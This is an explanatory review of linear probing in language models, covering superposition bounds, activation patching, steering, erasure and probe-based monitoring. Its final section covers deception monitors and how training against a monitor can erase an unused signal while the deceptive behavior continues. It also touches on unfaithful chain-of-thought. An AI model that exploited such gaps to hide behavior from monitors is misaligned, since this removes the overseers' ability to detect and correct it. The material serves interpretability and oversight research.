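The number of concepts (m) matters much less than the number active at once (k). Squaring m doubles the value in the last column, while doubling k quadruples it.

The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice uses random storage vectors with entries of 1/√d or −1/√d, which also serve as probes. The chance that two of them have a dot product larger than μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so once d reaches 4 ln m/μ², some choice of vectors keeps every pair within μ. At most k active concepts then disturb any reading by at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error within ε and gives

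d = 4k² ln m/ε².

For a million concepts, 20 of them active, and an error of 0.5, this is about 88,000 dimensions. The constants therefore matter a great deal, so the numbers in the table are not directly comparable with the width of a real model.

The proof that linear probes can't do much better starts from a matrix of dot products, with one row per probe and one column per storage vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the matrix's rank can't exceed d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a large matrix with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/4k concepts must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

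We can draw a graph with a point for each concept and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that this graph has enough lines that at least one probe receives interference from 2k other concepts. At least k of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction. A text that expresses exactly those k concepts shifts the reading by more than k × ε/k = ε, which exceeds the limit.

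### When more concepts are active

Garg and colleagues extended the lower bound to concepts that are either present or absent, where a probe only has to separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it using a hyperplane. The bound still holds if the probe adds a constant term or passes its score through an increasing function. The number of active concepts can therefore determine whether a concept is linearly separable.

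As a two-dimensional example of this, we can add a third concept along (0, 1) to the earlier pair at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with each concept either absent or present at strength 1. If a text expresses at most one concept, the possible activations are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The line where the two entries add up to 1.2 separates (0.6, 0.8) from the other three.

If a text can express two concepts at once, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can add up to (1, 1). The point (0.6, 0.8) now lies inside the square formed by four activations that lack its concept, so no straight line can separate it from them. No linear probe can therefore detect the concept reliably, even though the model stores it along a direction. The seven possible activations are still all different, so a non-linear decoder could recover every concept.

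A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the model stores a concept non-linearly. The bound applies to reading all m concepts at once, so any particular concept may still be readable. For example, a model could reserve one perpendicular dimension for truth, which would leave one fewer for everything else.

### Worst cases and typical texts

The k² cost comes from insisting that the probes work for every possible combination of concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asked instead how many dimensions are enough for a combination chosen in advance, if the storage directions are random. Without other noise, all m readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

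d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With the same million concepts, 20 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 3,100 dimensions instead of 88,000. Fewer dimensions are needed because interference from different concepts has random signs and partly cancels. Twenty overlaps of typical size 1/√d add up to about √20/√d, compared with 20/√d in the worst case, where they all have the same sign. For a single probe, the formula no longer depends on m, and about 850 dimensions are enough.

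A layer may be far too narrow to separate a concept exactly across every combination but wide enough to separate it on nearly all ordinary texts. This fits the high but imperfect scores that probes often achieve.

Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 concepts in 64 to 512 dimensions, agreed with the theory when failures were rare. But directions in real models aren't random, and Vompa describes the link to language models as speculative. Related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which helps a probe when they occur together but could cause errors when they don't, as in a text about Christmas in July.

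Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues studied such unfamiliar combinations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). In the example with three concepts, the line at 1.2 classifies every training text correctly if none of them combines (1, 0) with (0, 1), even if some contain other pairs. A new text that combines these two has the activation (1, 1). Its entries add up to 2, which is above 1.2, so the probe wrongly detects the third concept.

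In simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes were about 83% accurate on combinations of concepts absent from training. A non-linear method reached 92% by learning the storage vectors and then searching for a sparse explanation of each activation. The same kind of search reached about 97% when given the true storage vectors. With thousands of concepts, the non-linear method could no longer learn the vectors well and was less accurate than the linear probe.

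On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the non-linear method averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification tasks, and linear probes averaged 95.6%, so interference between concepts seems to reduce the probes' performance only slightly on these tasks. However, the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training.

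### Storing and computing

A model also has to compute with the concepts it stores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can preserve a set of yes-or-no concepts without computing which pairs occur together, as in the earlier example of "not" and the truth of a claim.

A layer seems able to compute with fewer concepts than it can store. For a fixed number of active concepts, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews one construction that carries out logical operations on roughly d^1.5 concepts at a time, and another that approaches d² by applying a cut-off after each stage to remove accumulated interference before it spreads. These constructions are theoretical, and a trained model may do better or worse.

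## Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

A probe can detect a concept perfectly from an activation even when the model doesn't use that information in what it writes. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records whether an argument is logically valid, the second whether its conclusion sounds plausible, and the later layers compute the answer from the second entry alone. A probe with weights (1, 0) then classifies every argument's validity correctly, but changing the first entry never changes the answer.

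Training does not prevent a probe from finding a direction the model doesn't use. The probe is trained to predict the researcher's labels, while the model is trained to predict text, so they can easily depend on different entries of the activation vector. The model may also have computed the concept as a by-product of something else.

A probe might read a concept very well from activations that cannot affect the output. When a transformer starts its reply, it needs next-token scores only at the end of the prompt, so the last layer's activations at all the earlier tokens are unused. In Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, this is true of many more layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) points out that the last 18 of the model's 42 layers reuse the vectors that attention computed in earlier layers. Later computation therefore does not use the activations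 from layer 23 onwards, except those at the final token.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. That is true only of an ideal probe, because a real one can miss information that affects the output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector steered the output even though a two-layer probe and two other decoding methods had failed to find the answer.

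### Near-perfect probes and near-chance answers

In *When Decodability Is Not Enough*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) gave five open-weight models matched pairs of valid and invalid arguments, which varied in type of inference, subject, wording and difficulty. The models judged validity with near-chance accuracy, but probes often decoded it almost perfectly. The probes also did well on wordings, subjects and types of inference absent from their training data, and on arguments that the model had judged wrongly.

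The probes generalized only within clear limits in exhaustive tests that left out one condition at a time, so they may partly detect features of particular argument forms. Changing activations along the probes' directions also had only weak effects, and comparison with random directions showed that these effects were not specific to the probes' directions. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava conclude that representing validity, expressing it in an answer and using it causally are different things.

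Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers favours the probe, because only the probe was fitted to labelled examples. Suppose half the arguments in a test are valid, and a model's log-odds for "valid" are 3 when the argument is valid and 1 when it isn't. The model answers "valid" every time and is right half the time, although its log-odds separate the two groups perfectly. Its output distinguishes valid from invalid arguments, and only the cut-off is wrong. Researchers can check for this by computing AUROC from the model's log-odds as well as measuring the accuracy of its answers.

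In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a similar gap on questions about cause and effect where the evidence supports an answer that goes against common sense. A linear probe recovered the supported answer with about 97% accuracy, while the model's own "yes" or "no" was right about half the time. They argue that a model can therefore answer wrongly either because it lacks the internal signal or because its answer doesn't reflect it.

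Other models have done better on logic. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi et al., 2026), the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models classified 81% to 91% of arguments correctly without written reasoning, and all ten models tested exceeded 89% when they reasoned step by step. The near-chance answers in the other study are therefore specific to its five models and its prompts, and don't show that language models in general fail to use validity when they answer. Bertolazzi et al. also found that steering with a plausibility vector biased models' judgements of validity, and that steering with validity vectors biased their judgements of plausibility.

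### Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping activations, steering and erasure can each test whether a model uses what a probe finds. Swapping, which researchers usually call *activation patching*, puts an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, as Marks and Tegmark did with their statements about Toronto and Chicago. The effect is the fraction of the gap between the two runs' answers that the swap closes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, an effect near 1 means that the activation is sufficient to switch the answer. The activation may still not be necessary, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

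The method can have a large effect in one model and almost none in another, even when a probe can read the concept in both. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested problems in which an unstated practical constraint rules out a tempting shortcut. For 100 scenarios per model, the experiment copied the activation from a prompt that stated the constraint into the ordinary prompt, at the layer where the probe performed best. In Qwen3-14B, the log-odds of the right answer against the shortcut rose from 1.40 to 7.78, which multiplies the odds by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, the log-odds fell by 0.07, although a probe at that layer was 88% accurate.

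The null result rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that this activation at this layer was not enough to change GPT-OSS-20B's decision. The model could still use the constraint at another token or an earlier layer, and the layer where a probe works best is often not the layer where a change has the most effect.

A positive result needs controls, because any unusual replacement activation might disturb the output. *Language models seek help* used three controls in its study of when models ask for help. It swapped activations in both directions between two conditions, added random perturbations of the same length, and replaced activations with themselves, which should change nothing. It also chose the layers using 128 questions from one dataset, then tested on 512 questions from another.

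Even a well-controlled swap of a whole activation doesn't test the probe's direction, since the activation carries everything else the model recorded there. Researchers can narrow the swap to the component along the probe's weights w. If h is the original activation and s is the one from the other run, the new activation is

h′ = h + [w·(s − h) / w·w] w.

Swapping the component along a direction from one activation into another can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that such a swap can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a probe can read a concept from the first entry of an activation, which is 1 or −1, but no later layer uses that entry. The second entry is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. Swapping the component along (1, 1) from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second entry is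 now nonzero, so the output changes as if the model had been using the concept. Swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, so comparing the two swaps reveals the misleading result in this example.

### Steering with the probe's direction

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to change the output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found the largest mismatch between steering and probing. It tested the Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. From 1,000 training steps, the first of these points, onward, probes for the concepts in four families of tasks had an AUROC of at least 0.990. Steering along the same directions had no measurable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training point.

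Only one of the other five showed a clear positive effect, 2.49 standard deviations from zero. This is weak evidence, because 48 independent tests of directions that do nothing would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one result that far from zero. During training, the models' outputs only gradually became as informative about the answer as the probes. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output layer's answer information reached an AUROC of 0.909 at the last training point.

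These failures don't prove that the models didn't use the concepts, because the experiment steered along the same direction the probe used to read them. As the cat and two-cloud examples showed, the best direction for a probe can be a poor one to add to the activations. Repeating the experiment with the difference in means would help to show whether the models don't use the concepts or the steering vector was unsuitable.

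*Representation Without Control* (2026) found the same mismatch in a Gemma model. It studied the realization effect, which is gamblers' tendency to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. A linear probe could read the relevant condition from the residual stream, but steering failed to control the model's choices. The paper leaves open whether the mismatch is specific to Gemma, to the realization effect or to tasks with numerical answers.

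### Which steering vectors work

Steering can also work on average but fail on many individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for geometric measures that predict this unreliability. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each steering vector was a difference in means, the average difference between the two answers' activations over many questions.

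Two measures predicted how reliably the vector worked across datasets:

- *directional agreement*: the cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector
- *separation along the steering line*: how far apart the activations for the two answers are along the difference in means, relative to their spread

If every question gives the difference (1, 0), the agreement is 1, and the steering vector is right for all of them. If half the questions give (1, 3) and the other half give (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but its cosine with each difference is only 0.32. The vector then moves every activation in a direction that matches none of the differences closely.

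The second measure can be low even when a probe scores well. In the two-cloud example, the gap between the means is 2.04 standard deviations along the discriminant but only 0.78 along the difference in means. A well-fitted probe would separate these clouds with an AUROC of 0.93, but they would count as hard to steer by Braun's measure.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. For some datasets, a simpler explanation may be that unrelated differences between the questions lower the directional agreement. Similarly, nothing in the two clouds is curved, and their poor separation comes entirely from noise in the second entry.

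Changing the training prompts did not make steering reliable. Seven types of prompt produced steering vectors with clearly different directions, but the vectors performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that reliability depends more on the behavior being steered than on the wording of the prompts used to extract the vector.

### What erasure removes

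Unlike swapping and steering, erasure tests whether the model can still do a task once the concept is gone. A common version is to project out the probe's direction and measure how much accuracy the model loses. This works only if the projection removes the concept, and in the two-cloud example, projecting out the discriminant did not remove it.

The table adds two imaginary models to that example, one whose answer depends only on the first entry of the activation and one whose answer depends only on the second. The numbers in it are the AUROC of each score.

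| Direction removed | Refitted probe | Model that uses the first entry | Model that uses the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Discriminant | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Difference in means | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second model does as well after the discriminant is removed as before, but it still uses the concept, because its answers depend on the part that remains. The first model does worse than chance, but that doesn't show that the task requires the concept, since a model that used the second entry could still do it. Only the removal in the last row takes away what both models rely on.

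*Refit the Probe* found this problem in trained networks. Most were small, with four layers and 128 numbers per activation. These covered five architectures: transformers, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state from token to token), and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). They learned three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three objects (permutation), and how deeply brackets are nested (brackets).

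Deleting the probe's direction removed up to 4.9% of networks' above-chance accuracy on parity and permutations, and close to a third of the transformer's on brackets. But in 58 of 60 training runs, probes refitted to the edited activations still came within 0.02 of their original accuracy. The losses therefore could not show whether the concept was necessary, although they would usually be taken to mean that the networks needed it for brackets and hardly at all for the other two tasks.

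The paper then used iterative nullspace projection to remove many directions, up to 100 in the small networks. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. It repeated the parity test on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the task. The table shows what share of its above-chance accuracy each network lost.

| Task | Network | Directions removed | Loss | Loss with random directions |
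|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Small transformer | 96 on average | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Small Mamba | 72 on average | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Permutations | Small transformer | 96 on average | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets | Small transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets | Small LSTM | 32 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Most of the performance on parity and permutations thus turned out to depend on directions that had seemed almost irrelevant to those tasks. The comparison with random directions matters most for brackets, where removing 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the small transformer's accuracy above chance.

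Some of the large losses do not establish that the model needs the concept, because the erasure was often incomplete. Removing 100 directions from the small LSTM eliminated 97% of its accuracy above chance, but a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. This shows that the network depends on those directions, but not that it would fail without the concept. In the pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance before the researchers' limit in only 4 of 16 cases.

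In one run of the small Mamba, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, close to chance, without hurting the network's performance. This is evidence that the network doesn't use parity, though parity might survive in a form that no linear probe can detect. The original parity result for the pretrained Mamba is explained by the activations varying no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting that direction hardly changed them.

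LEACE should need to remove far fewer directions for a yes-or-no concept such as parity, since by its theorem one projection that equalizes the two groups' means is enough. In an example from *Refit the Probe*, an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y). A probe may use only the first copy, and deleting its direction, (1, 0), leaves the second copy, (0, y). The difference in means points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0). Repeating the parity experiments with LEACE would remove less unrelated information and make any loss of accuracy easier to interpret.

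Swapping and erasure can also give different results at the same layer. At layer 22 of the pretrained Mamba, swapping activations recovered 97.5% of the gap in log-odds on parity, although deleting any single probe direction had barely hurt performance. The whole activation was enough to set the answer without any single direction in it being necessary.

### How cleanly an intervention changes a concept

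Any of these tests can mislead if the edit leaves part of the concept behind or changes something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both problems in BERT. The model had to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where "locks" is correct because "boy" is singular. The researchers tried to change the subject's number without changing that of the nearby noun "keys".

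They trained separate probes to check the result. *Completeness* is how close the probe's reading of the subject comes to the intended value, and *selectivity* is how little its reading of the other noun changes. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores zero. The table gives the best setting for each of four methods at the last layer.

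| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flips the number with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flips the number with a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removes the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as iterative nullspace projection, but it moves each activation to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries instead of deleting the directions. With most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form from 98.6% to almost zero, so the model almost always chose the wrong form. This is good evidence that BERT's output step uses these directions in the last layer.

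The low scores for removal are harder to interpret. Canby and colleagues count a removal as complete only if the checking probe gives singular and plural a probability of 50% each. If an edit removes all the information and the probe then labels every subject as singular with certainty, completeness is 0, even though the probe's output no longer depends on the sentence. Canby and colleagues also point out that every English subject is singular or plural, so the probes never saw activations like the edited ones in training. Refitting the probe on the edited activations avoids this second problem.

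No method was reliable in every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. An intervention that works near the output may therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles the same concept in earlier layers. The experiment also covered only one grammatical property in BERT, a small model from 2018.

### Monitoring with a signal the model ignores

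A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds. If a direction in the activations separates honest answers from deceptive ones, a monitor can use it to flag the deceptive ones, whether or not the direction helped produce them.

There is good evidence in narrow settings that a probe can be useful whether or not the model uses the direction it finds. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming problem would pass the tests. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. A developer could use such a probe to send likely failures to a stronger model before the first model writes anything.

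A probe can also be more accurate than the model's own verdict. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that assess whether an AI agent's actions worked, and that tend to rely on the agent's record over what happened. In a simulated online shop, the open models' own scores had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, while probes on their activations reached 1.00. On phone tasks, probes reached 0.77 to 0.80, while a classifier given only the text reached 0.59. A probe trained on ten labelled phone episodes did better than the model's final score.

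The reply holds only if the signal still tracks the outcome in the cases the monitor will face. *Claim Laundering* recommends training the detector on labelled examples from the agent it will watch, because mismatched synthetic examples worked less well. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. A probe in Llama detected one kind that other measures missed, and a probe in Qwen detected another, but neither probe transferred to the other kind.

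A probe's usefulness also depends on what the monitor is supposed to predict. Goel and colleagues' probe detected corrupted arithmetic but barely predicted wrong final answers, so it is useful for checking the input but nearly useless for deciding whether to trust the result. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) decode simple statements from the activations, such as "Greg is a nurse", so that a monitor can compare them with the model's answer. This task suits such signals better, but it relies on their hypothesis that models represent the prompt faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully.

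A signal the model doesn't use is also easier to lose during training. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off the monitor, the easiest change may be to stop recording the concept in that direction, since the model's answers don't depend on it. The monitor would then stop flagging the behavior even though the behavior hadn't changed. Removing a signal that the model does use would tend to change the behavior too. Developers who rely on an unused signal therefore have to keep the probe out of training, and refit and retest it whenever the model changes.
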